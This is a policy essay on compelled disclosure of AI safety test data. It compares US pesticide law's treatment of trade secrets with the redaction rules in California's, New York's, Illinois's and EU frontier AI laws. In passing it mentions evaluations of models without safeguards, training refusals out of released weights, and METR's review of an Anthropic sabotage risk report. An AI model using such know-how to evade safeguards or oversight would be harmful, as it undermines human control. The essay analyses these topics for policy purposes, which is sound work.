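# Compelled disclosure of AI safety test data: what pesticide law offers as a model

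## Trade secrets, AI safety data and pesticide registration: the basics

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to reveal information that its owner would rather keep private. Governments tend to impose it where a company knows more than anyone else about the dangers of its product, usually because the company ran the tests. Those tests cost money, and a rival could often profit from the methods and results, so the company may hold them as trade secrets. Lawmakers then have to decide who may see them.

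The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) governs the sale of pesticides in the US. For decades, it has opened the health and safety studies behind registered products to the public, even when those studies contain trade secrets. Legislators are now working out how to handle trade secrets in the safety data of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they could borrow from the pesticide scheme.

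### What counts as a trade secret

To be a trade secret in American law, information must have economic value because other people do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information, including methods and procedures. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gives a similar definition and specifies that the information must actually be secret and not readily discoverable by competitors through proper means.

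Trade secrets used to be a narrower category. In *Into Uncharted Waters*, Kilic (2024) traces its expansion from a 1939 description, which covered a process or device in continuous use in a business, to a 1979 model law, since adopted by nearly every state, which protects valuable secret information in general. According to Kilic, it is now hard to say with confidence that any given piece of valuable company data is not a trade secret.

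A developer might spend three months trying to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, only to find that the technique does not work. A rival who knew this would save the three months, so if the developer has kept the failure secret, it can plausibly claim it as a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists knowledge of what does not work among the things an AI company could protect. But an outsider trying to judge how well the model's safeguards hold would also want to know about the failure.

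Evaluation methods raise the same difficulty. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient new evaluation, which any competitor could rebuild after hearing its basic premise. Even a one-line description would reveal the secret, so the developer could redact the whole procedure from a public document. He adds that the fact that a company is pursuing some capability might also qualify as a trade secret.

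Not all AI safety test data qualifies as a trade secret. A score that the company has already advertised isn't secret, and a test that nobody would bother to copy has no value from secrecy. An examiner reviews a patent application before a patent is granted, but nobody checks a trade secret claim in advance, and its first real examination often comes in court. Hattingh points out that until then, a firm has every reason to treat a doubtful claim as a valid one.

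### What a frontier developer holds

Safety data means the aims, methods and results of tests of a product's effects. For AI, it means evaluation results, incident records and related working papers.

Before releasing a model, developers add safeguards by training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. An evaluation done before these safeguards are added measures what the model could do for someone who bypassed them all, while one done afterward measures what an ordinary customer or a moderately determined attacker can get from it. Refusal training is often mixed in with the rest of a model's training, so a version without safeguards may not exist unless the developer builds one for the test.

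Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that testing a model only with its safeguards or only without them can mislead. A model that refuses every dangerous request looks safe. But if the unguarded version can cause real harm, only the refusals prevent it, and the company should not release the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), since anyone holding them could train the refusals out. A model that complies with dangerous requests but lacks the skill to help may be fine to release, but its compliance is a warning that the same safeguards will fail on a more capable successor. Both results can understate the danger, because testers may not draw out everything an unguarded model can do and attackers keep finding new ways past the safeguards.

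Around the results sits a larger body of material:

- test methods, meaning the questions or tasks, the scoring rules, and the tools the testers gave the model;
- transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote and did during a test;
- risk assessments, in which staff judge what the results add up to and whether to release;
- incident logs, which record what went wrong in testing or in use.

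There is a public safety argument for withholding some of this material, even if the developer has no competitors. For example, a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous is itself dangerous.

### Who sees it now

Staff who build and test a model can see most of this. Outside evaluators see less, whether the developer hires them or only gives them access. A review by Bowen and colleagues in early 2025 found that independent testers, including the research group METR and the British government's AI institute, worked mainly on models with safeguards in place, through the same sort of interface that customers use. Limited access to versions without safeguards was a likely reason. An evaluator working this way can produce its own results without ever seeing the developer's.

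Government testers in the United States work under a voluntary arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June, called for a framework through which developers could give federal agencies access to certain frontier models, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The agencies measure the models' cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. The order provides for access to the models but does not mention the developers' own test records, so an agency could complete its assessment without seeing any company files.

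Little of this reaches anyone else. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), another weakness is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to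 catch a mistake.

Access is also becoming political. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that the White House wants American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tests them. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, known as CAISI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News.

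The public gets what developers choose to publish, plus whatever newer state and EU laws require. Voluntary publication has varied widely, as the early 2025 review showed for models that are now long out of date. OpenAI had reported detailed results for o1 from before and after safeguards were added. Anthropic had reported only on versions with few refusals, and Google only on versions of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards. Meta had publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear testing for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and DeepSeek's report on V3 contained no safety evaluation.

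### How a pesticide reaches the market

A pesticide company has much less choice, because it generally may not sell its product in the United States without a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* calls the registration a license. The company that holds it is the registrant.

According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, the process begins with an application. The company supplies the identity and quantity of every chemical in the product, a proposed label, evidence that its manufacturing process is reliable, and studies of the risks to health and the environment. The National Pesticide Information Center's guide, *Data Requirements for Pesticide Registration*, groups the many studies under nine questions. These include how toxic the product is to people and domestic animals, how much of it farm workers are exposed to when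 they enter a treated field, whether the spray drifts, how fast the chemical breaks down and whether it moves into water, and what residue stays on the crop.

EPA scientists review the studies and use them to write risk assessments. Other experts, mostly inside the agency, then check the assessments. The agency weighs the risks against the product's benefits, with stricter rules for residues on food. It can ask for changes to reduce a risk, often a new restriction on the label, before it registers the product or refuses. It must review each registration again at least once every 15 years.

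A company applying to register a pesticide must submit toxicity studies or cite existing ones, because EPA does not run the tests itself. CropLife America, the manufacturers' association, puts the cost of the required studies in the millions of dollars for each new active ingredient and argues that the applicant should pay it rather than the taxpayer. That seems fair, but as a result, nearly everything the public can know about a new pesticide comes from the company that hopes to sell it.

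To help ensure that such studies are reliable, EPA publishes standard test guidelines, requires the raw data so that its staff can verify results, audits laboratories, and reads the independent scientific literature, though it finds that many published papers give too little detail for a full check. But it has audited few laboratories. GAO's *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report from Congress's audit office, found that EPA inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year from 2009 to 2013, out of an estimated 1,400. At that pace, inspecting every laboratory would take between 17 and 28 years.

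*Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* (Benbrook, Perry and colleagues, 2021) proposes ending the dependence on industry studies by using manufacturers' fees to pay for core toxicology at laboratories with no tie to the seller. It also objects that most US risk assessments rest on studies of the nearly pure active ingredient, while farmers spray a mixture whose other ingredients can make it more toxic. Readers of an AI evaluation similarly need to know which version of the model the testers used.

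A pesticide study typically follows a public guideline, so its method contains little to keep secret, and its value lies in the results and the money spent producing them. AI developers, by contrast, often devise their own evaluations, and the method may then be the most valuable part.

### Submission, publication and reliance

Arguments about disclosure tend to run together three acts that have different effects on the company that paid for the data.

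Submission is giving data to a regulator. If the regulator keeps the data confidential, the company's rivals learn nothing and the secret survives.

Publication means making data available to everyone, either in full or after redaction, the removal of protected passages. Any secrets in the published part stop being secret, and no later court order can undo that. Publication also lets strangers check the work, which submission does not. Lutter, Barrow and colleagues (2012) argue in *Data Disclosure for Chemical Evaluations* that nobody can definitively judge a scientific result unless researchers release enough data and detail for others to try to reproduce it. Their proposal came out of a meeting that CropLife America sponsored, so the industry's critics are not the only ones who argue for openness. The paper also reports that EPA already had access to the data behind registrants' studies,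 but a member of the public who wanted an unreleased study had to file a formal request for that study and wait for the agency to redact it.

Reliance occurs when a regulator counts one company's study in favor of another company's application. Suppose company A has paid for years of animal studies on an insecticide, and company B wants to sell a product with the same active ingredient. B does not have to repeat the studies. Under the federal rule that J. J. Keller reprints, B can cite a study of A's by its title or EPA file number, without having read it, provided that the study is not in a period of exclusive use and that B has notified A and offered to pay. Even if EPA keeps A's secrets, A loses something because its competitor reaches the market without the cost of testing. An applicant that ignores the payment requirement risks having its application denied, according to the data compensation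 chapter of EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021).

International trade law also treats the disclosure of test data separately from its commercial use. Kilic quotes the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which requires governments that demand undisclosed test data on new drugs and farm chemicals to protect the data against "unfair commercial use." A separate sentence requires them to protect the same data against disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to keep the data from unfair commercial use. A government that controls what competitors can do with a study therefore has more freedom to publish it.

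Objections to confidential submission, publication and reliance are easier to weigh separately. A developer worried that a rival will copy its test method has a reason to resist publication, but a much weaker reason to resist confidential submission. A developer that resents paying for tests that benefit others may be objecting to reliance. Secrecy would not address that objection, because a competitor can rely on a study without seeing it.

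AI already has examples of two of these acts. A developer that posts evaluation results on its website publishes without submitting anything. The federal framework comes close to submission without publication, except that the government receives a model and does its own testing. Reliance has no real counterpart yet, because it depends on a license that an applicant must support with data, and the June order expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing of new models. A rival might still use a published evaluation to build a better model, but that would be an effect of publication, and a rule about paying for cited studies would not cover it.

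## What AI laws now make developers publish and let them withhold

Pesticide companies must submit safety studies and get a license before they sell a product, but no American law requires the same of AI developers before they release a model. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The European Union has similar rules, and its regulator receives much more material. All of these laws let developers keep trade secrets from the public, and no official in the three states is responsible for checking what developers withhold.

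### Three states, one redaction clause

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

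A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risk is narrowly defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Tests of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm fall outside this definition, so developers can keep the results private.

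The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. Much of it is basic, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Developers also report serious incidents to the office. Both kinds of filing are exempt from public records requests. The internal-use assessments were originally going to be public, but late amendments made them confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

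The developer may redact its public documents when "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York and Illinois copied this clause almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act requires more detail in the framework than California's law does, and it lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider further publication requirements.

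Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, becoming the first state to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes to comply. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions and sends the state the same redacted copy.

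New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts but no safety data, and neither law lets the regulator reject it because the model is dangerous. The requirement therefore only slightly resembles pesticide registration.

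### More for the regulator in Europe

The EU's AI Act covers more models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, puts the threshold for models deployed in the EU at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The EU's AI Office can grant waivers. Developers can comply by following a Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way and may face more requests for information. Enforcement began in August 2026.

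Signatories to the Code give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish summarized versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. Europe therefore relies mainly on confidential submission, while the American states rely on publication.

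The Code also addresses the quality of the tests. Kodama and Chen report that outside evaluators should have adequate access, which may include a version of the model with minimal safeguards, and they recommend at least 20 business days with it before release. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved but sets no minimum level of access.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
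|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver |
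| **What the public gets** | Safety framework; report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Same documents, with a more detailed framework | Same documents as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summarized framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| **What only the government gets** | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
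| **Grounds for withholding** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
| **Who can check a redaction** | No designated reviewer | No designated reviewer | Independent auditor | AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

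### From internal draft to public report

Suppose a large developer in California has tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The internal report contains the test questions, the scoring rules, transcripts, and results with and without safeguards. It also records that one safeguard failed and that an employee thought the company had set its danger threshold too high.

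Most of this information is left out before any redaction, because SB 53 requires only summaries of the assessment and its results. A developer can write two pages concluding that the model is below the threshold. If it leaves out the failed safeguard and the dissent, it arguably doesn't have to explain the omission, because it hasn't redacted anything from the published document. The duty to keep unredacted information for five years may not cover the omitted material either. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

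The developer's lawyers then go through the two pages. They remove a paragraph about a new testing method, which they claim as a trade secret. They also remove, on public safety grounds, a sentence naming the laboratory step on which the model gave the most help. The developer adds a short note giving the reason for each cut and posts the report on its website. It keeps the full version and sends no copy to the state.

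A reader of the public report learns that the developer judged the model safe enough to release and that two passages are missing. The reader can't tell how close the model came to the threshold, whether the testers also tried it without safeguards, or whether any safeguard failed. The public safety redaction is easy to defend. The trade secret redaction may be legitimate too, but the reader has to trust the company on that.

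A framework goes through the same process, and the developer has even more control over its contents. Hattingh observes that companies have a lot of freedom to decide what goes into these documents and how to frame it. SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less and to write vaguely, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

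### What companies have left out

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quoted Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, as saying that the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things." The article also reported that companies were unsure how to protect their trade secrets while complying. Anthropic posted a framework for the law in December 2025.

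Few outsiders see the full versions of such documents, so it is hard to know what the published versions omit. The state does not have to count or examine the redactions. The best evidence comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reports are much more detailed than the summaries SB 53 requires, so they probably show a developer being more open than usual.

One report assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in early 2026. The public version left out five passages. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR's review (2026) covered both the argument and the redactions.

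In another report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in this report. Even so, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that it relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. This included internal tests and a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

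Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. It disclosed elsewhere that five of them had initially given other answers, and it had followed up with each. METR learned through private correspondence that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The other 15 eventually chose the lowest option on the form, "unlikely," which was defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would therefore have picked the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

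METR judged that the report alone did not establish its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low based on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's record since release. It expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. A rule about redactions would not have exposed this problem, because Anthropic had summarized the evidence rather than redacted it.

METR was not fully independent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though the review appeared without redactions. METR also did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the nonpublic evidence out of its report.

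METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar exercise with more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own businesses. METR stated that, except where noted otherwise, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This gives readers some assurance about the gaps without revealing any secrets. But participation was voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing review could have declined.

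Outside review has not become routine even at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review and had not done so. Zvi also speculated that an unreleased system called "Model 2" might be a specialist tool for internal work or might be too dangerous to release, possibilities with very different implications for safety.

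### Can anyone challenge a redaction?

Hattingh criticized the state bills in a September 2025 article, before any had become law. He objected that a developer could withhold a trade secret no matter how much the public needed the information, and that nobody would check whether the information really was a trade secret. He wanted an exception for information essential to understanding catastrophic risks, and a procedure for the state to contest redactions.

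His objection about the public's need for information applies to all three enacted laws, none of which weighs the value of a secret against the danger of hiding it. He slightly overstated the freedom developers have under the laws as they now stand. He described the bills as allowing any redaction a developer considers necessary, but the enacted clause requires the redaction to be necessary, and a court could disagree with the company. Andrea Martinez warns in the American University Business Law Review that a developer that redacts too much could face penalties for failing to comply.

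I would not expect that threat to deter many companies, but it is a real limit on paper.

The attorney general would have to suspect an improper redaction without seeing the redacted passage. The maximum fine is also small, at $1 million, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Legislators cut it from $10 million late in the process.

Whether anyone tests the claims now depends on the state. California's law still provides for no reviewer, as Hattingh described. New York's law became weaker after he wrote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the version the governor first signed, which gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols and required annual audits. The final version includes neither provision. The new state office could write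 a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, but the law does not require the copies to be unredacted.

In Illinois, by contrast, an auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the redaction clause, so the audit should cover whether redactions were necessary. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. Hattingh doubted that private auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade secret claim. The enacted text does little to resolve that doubt, since it requires experience with experts in model safety but does not mention trade secret law. An auditor who finds an unjustified redaction can report it but can't order the developer to restore the text, and the developer may redact the audit report before the state reads it.

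### The case for allowing redactions

American courts can treat trade secrets as property, so a law that forces companies to publish them risks a lawsuit. The developer xAI has brought one against a separate California law on training data. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) describes SB 53's redaction right as a "safety valve" that can reduce exposure to such claims, but concedes that it may undercut some of the law's transparency goals.

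Another argument is political, since concessions to developers seem to have helped these laws pass. A mid-2025 version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law does not. In Illinois, amendments on protecting proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Only five senators voted against it and the House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Compromise worked, but this record is not evidence that the redaction clause itself decided any votes.

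Both arguments are good reasons to let developers redact, but much weaker reasons to leave the redactions unchecked. A state official could check the full document in confidence, and industry supported an Illinois law that gives an auditor full access.

Confidential review carries risks because each additional reader could leak the information. Martinez adds that developers often hold other companies' information under nondisclosure agreements. SB 53's redaction clause applies only to published documents, so a developer may have to include a supplier's secrets in a filing to the state and risk breaching its contract. She recommends that companies write exceptions into these agreements for disclosures the law requires, which could solve much of this problem.

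### Federal efforts to override the states

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without creating a comparable duty to publish. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The order can't invalidate a state law by itself. That would take Congress, a court, or an agency acting within powers Congress has given it. The voluntary testing framework that the White House ordered in June 2026 does not require developers to publish anything.

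California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but the state publication duties would remain. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole Act by following a federal standard that requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. These conditions do not mention publishing a framework, so a federal system that kept everything confidential might qualify. Illinois officials could dispute that reading, because the federal standard must also address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Act.

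SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer, so a confidentiality term in a defense contract might keep some test results out of a public report.

In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still described an emerging patchwork of state laws. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40% of the US AI market, and supporters hope this share will turn the three states' rules into a national standard. This may already be happening with publication, since readers in every other state can see a framework posted online for California, with the same passages withheld.

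## How pesticide law separates safety data from trade secrets

State AI laws let a developer cut trade secrets from its public documents, even when those secrets matter to safety. Pesticide law had a similar rule from 1972 to 1978. Congress replaced it because it led to very little disclosure and years of argument over which studies were trade secrets. Now a company can't keep a safety study on a registered pesticide from the public, even if the study is a trade secret. It can withhold only a few kinds of information, mainly about how it makes the product and what it mixes with the active ingredient.

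### Trade secrets without a definition

FIFRA was mostly a labeling law when Congress passed it in 1947. The Department of Agriculture, which ran the program until EPA took over in 1970, could ask a manufacturer for the tests behind the claims on its label. The Act made it illegal to reveal product formulas but did not mention safety studies. *Disclosure of Pesticide Safety Data* (Safir and Davis, 1982) found that the department kept the studies confidential anyway, under its own regulations.

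This mattered little while the department asked for few studies. By 1971, regulators wanted many more, and manufacturers were complaining to Congress about the cost. They argued that publishing the studies would discourage research, according to EPA's *Brief for the appellant* in the later Supreme Court case Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto.

An appendix to *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle*, a 1978 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reconstructs the debate that followed. Representative Kyl, one of the managers of the House bill, said that developing and testing a single pesticide cost $12 million to $14 million, and that manufacturers would stop looking for alternatives if the investment became a bad one. The House passed the bill over the objection of Representative Abzug, who said it let the industry choose which of its data stayed secret and would "shield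 toxicity data from the public eye on a permanent basis."

The Senate was more divided. Its Agriculture Committee wanted to protect research, and its Commerce Committee wanted disclosure. They settled on a bill that protected trade secrets but let officials release them to protect public health. Negotiators from the two chambers removed that exception from the final version.

Under the 1972 amendments, a company could mark the parts of its submission it considered trade secrets. EPA could not publish anything its administrator judged to contain or relate to a trade secret. Another provision required the agency to publish the data behind each registration within 30 days, except what the secrecy rule protected. Congress never defined "trade secret," so EPA and the courts had to decide whether the exception covered a few formulas or nearly every study in the files.

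### Chevron and Mobay

EPA chose the narrow reading, determining in March 1976 that test data were not confidential unless they revealed a formula, a manufacturing or quality control method, or information from an application it had not yet approved. That summer, it sent manufacturers lists of the studies it planned to release, and they had about a month to sue.

Chevron sued over its studies on four products, including the fungicide captan, and won in January 1978. The provision that required EPA to publish test data made an exception for trade secrets, and the court reasoned that this exception would have been pointless if test data could never be trade secrets. The court also took the removal of the public health exception as a sign that the House's more protective view had prevailed.

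EPA therefore had to consider what the data cost to produce, how much they were worth to competitors, whether others already had them, and how carefully the company had guarded them. The agency objected that reviewing so much material line by line would be unmanageable. The court answered that impracticality did not excuse EPA from following the law, but suggested that the agency might write rules to make the review easier.

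Two months later, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri reached much the same conclusion in *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1978). It adopted the 1939 description of a trade secret from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, and told EPA to apply it case by case. The court expected many studies to fail the test, for example because they used well-known methods or a rival could easily repeat them.

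Neither court found that any particular study was a trade secret, and both sent the question back to EPA. But the rulings gave the manufacturers the delay they most needed, because EPA had decades of studies on file and could not release one marked as secret until it had examined the claim.

The 1972 rule also blocked registrations. EPA could not rely on one company's trade secrets to approve another company's product without the first company's permission, so a manufacturer could obstruct its rivals by marking its studies as secret. Many did, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania in *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), a later case brought by the same company. EPA had to re-register some 40,000 older products under stricter standards, and its own data were incomplete and unreliable. The agency's Supreme Court brief quotes another judge's finding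 that the registration of new pesticides "simply ground to a halt," partly because of the trade secret disputes.

Safir and Davis recount that in the mid-1970s, federal investigators found fraud at the country's largest private pesticide testing laboratory. This made it harder to ask the public to trust studies it could not read.

### What section 10(d) opens and what it protects

Congress responded in September 1978 by adding paragraph (d) to section 10 of FIFRA. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, makes available to the public all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test of a registered or previously registered pesticide. This includes tests of the pesticide's separate ingredients, impurities and breakdown products. The paragraph also covers any information about the pesticide's effects on living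 things or its behavior in the environment.

The wording prevents a company from disclosing its results while withholding its method as a trade secret. This was a real concession, because the design of some tests can be proprietary. The Chevron court had given tests for residues on crops as an example, though it noted that safety tests may be fairly standard.

Congress did not change what counts as a trade secret. Section 10(b) still bans publishing trade secrets, but paragraph (d) now limits that ban. A toxicity study can therefore meet every part of the definition in Mobay and still be open to the public. This made EPA's job much easier, because its staff could sort most material by subject without estimating what each study was worth to a competitor.

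Paragraph (d)(1) does not authorize the release of three kinds of information:

- (A) manufacturing or quality control processes;
- (B) details of methods for testing, detecting or measuring the quantity of a deliberately added inert ingredient;
- (C) the identity or percentage of a deliberately added inert ingredient.

An inert ingredient is anything a manufacturer intentionally adds to a pesticide besides the active ingredient. As J. J. Keller points out, the name does not mean that the ingredient is non-toxic.

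The second exclusion covers only methods for measuring inert ingredients, not test methods in general. It probably exists to support the third, since describing how to measure a solvent would usually reveal what the solvent is. A new way of detecting tumors gets no protection, and neither does an impurity that the manufacturer didn't add on purpose, unless describing the impurity would reveal the manufacturing process.

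Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential data*, information in these three categories is secret only if it also meets the ordinary standards for confidentiality. A company that had already advertised an inert ingredient would presumably lose its claim to confidentiality for that ingredient.

EPA can override the exclusions if it first decides that the public needs the information to avoid an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It must notify the company by certified mail and wait 30 days, or as few as 10 if the danger to public health is imminent and substantial. The company can ask a federal court to stop the release. The judge can block the release, or limit who receives the information, to the extent that disclosure isn't required to protect against the risk. For these narrow categories, Congress restored something close to the public health exception it had dropped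 in 1972. EPA's registration manual describes disclosures of otherwise protected information as rare.

EPA can share trade secrets with some people without releasing them to the public. The regulation, as reprinted by FindLaw, lets the agency give confidential information to doctors, hospitals, veterinarians and others who need it to treat an illness or prevent imminent harm. Section 10(e) lets EPA share it with contractors who need it for their work and take the required security precautions. An official or contractor who knowingly and willfully leaks protected material faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. EPA can also disclose production, sales and inventory figures during a public proceeding on whether a pesticide is too harmful, if it finds that the public interest requires it.

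### New chemicals and old ones

The duty to disclose applies only to a "registered or previously registered" pesticide, which the regulations define by active ingredient. If a manufacturer applies to use an old weedkiller on a new crop, its new studies are subject to disclosure while the application is pending, because the ingredient is already registered. The duty also continues after a product leaves the market.

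EPA (1994) explained that when a chemical has never been registered, the agency does not treat studies on it as subject to mandatory disclosure and instead applies its general confidentiality rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability of material in support of registration* requires EPA to make the data behind its decision available on request within 30 days of approval.

The delay protects applicants whose chemicals never reach the market, who would otherwise have given away their research and received nothing. But it also means that independent scientists may be unable to read the studies on a new pesticide when their objections could do the most good. According to EPA's brief, Congress wanted the public to be able to take part in registration decisions as well as evaluate them. For a wholly new chemical, the rule does much more to help the public evaluate the decision than to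 help it take part.

### A rat study goes through the system

Suppose a company wants to register a fungicide with a new active ingredient. Its laboratory feeds the chemical to rats for two years, and the rats on the highest dose develop more liver tumors than the untreated ones. The study report contains the study plan, the tumor counts for each animal, and a pathologist's interpretation of them. It also describes how the factory made the test batch, names a stabilizer the company added, and gives the method chemists used to measure it.

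On page 2, the company must state either that it claims nothing in the document as confidential or that it has moved the confidential information to an attachment. It chooses the second statement and moves the passages about the factory and the stabilizer to the back of the report, under a separate title page. It labels each passage with the exclusion it relies on and marks the place in the report where the passage had been. EPA does not recognize any other kind of claim, so stamping "confidential" across the tumor tables would have no effect.

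The submitter must state on page 4 of the report whether the results meet EPA's criteria for flagging a possible adverse effect. EPA checks the report's format and gives the study an archive number, called an MRID, which anyone can later use to request the study.

| Part of the report | Where the company puts it | Can the public get it after registration? |
|---|---|---|
| Study plan, doses, tumor counts, pathologist's interpretation | Main report | Yes, on request |
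| How the factory made the test batch | Attachment, exclusion A | Only if the claim fails or EPA uses the override |
| How chemists measured the stabilizer | Attachment, exclusion B | Same |
| Name and percentage of the stabilizer | Attachment, exclusion C | Same |

A toxicologist hears about the study while EPA is still reviewing the application and asks for a copy. Because the ingredient is new, the company could have claimed the tumor data as confidential during the review too. If it did, she will probably have to wait.

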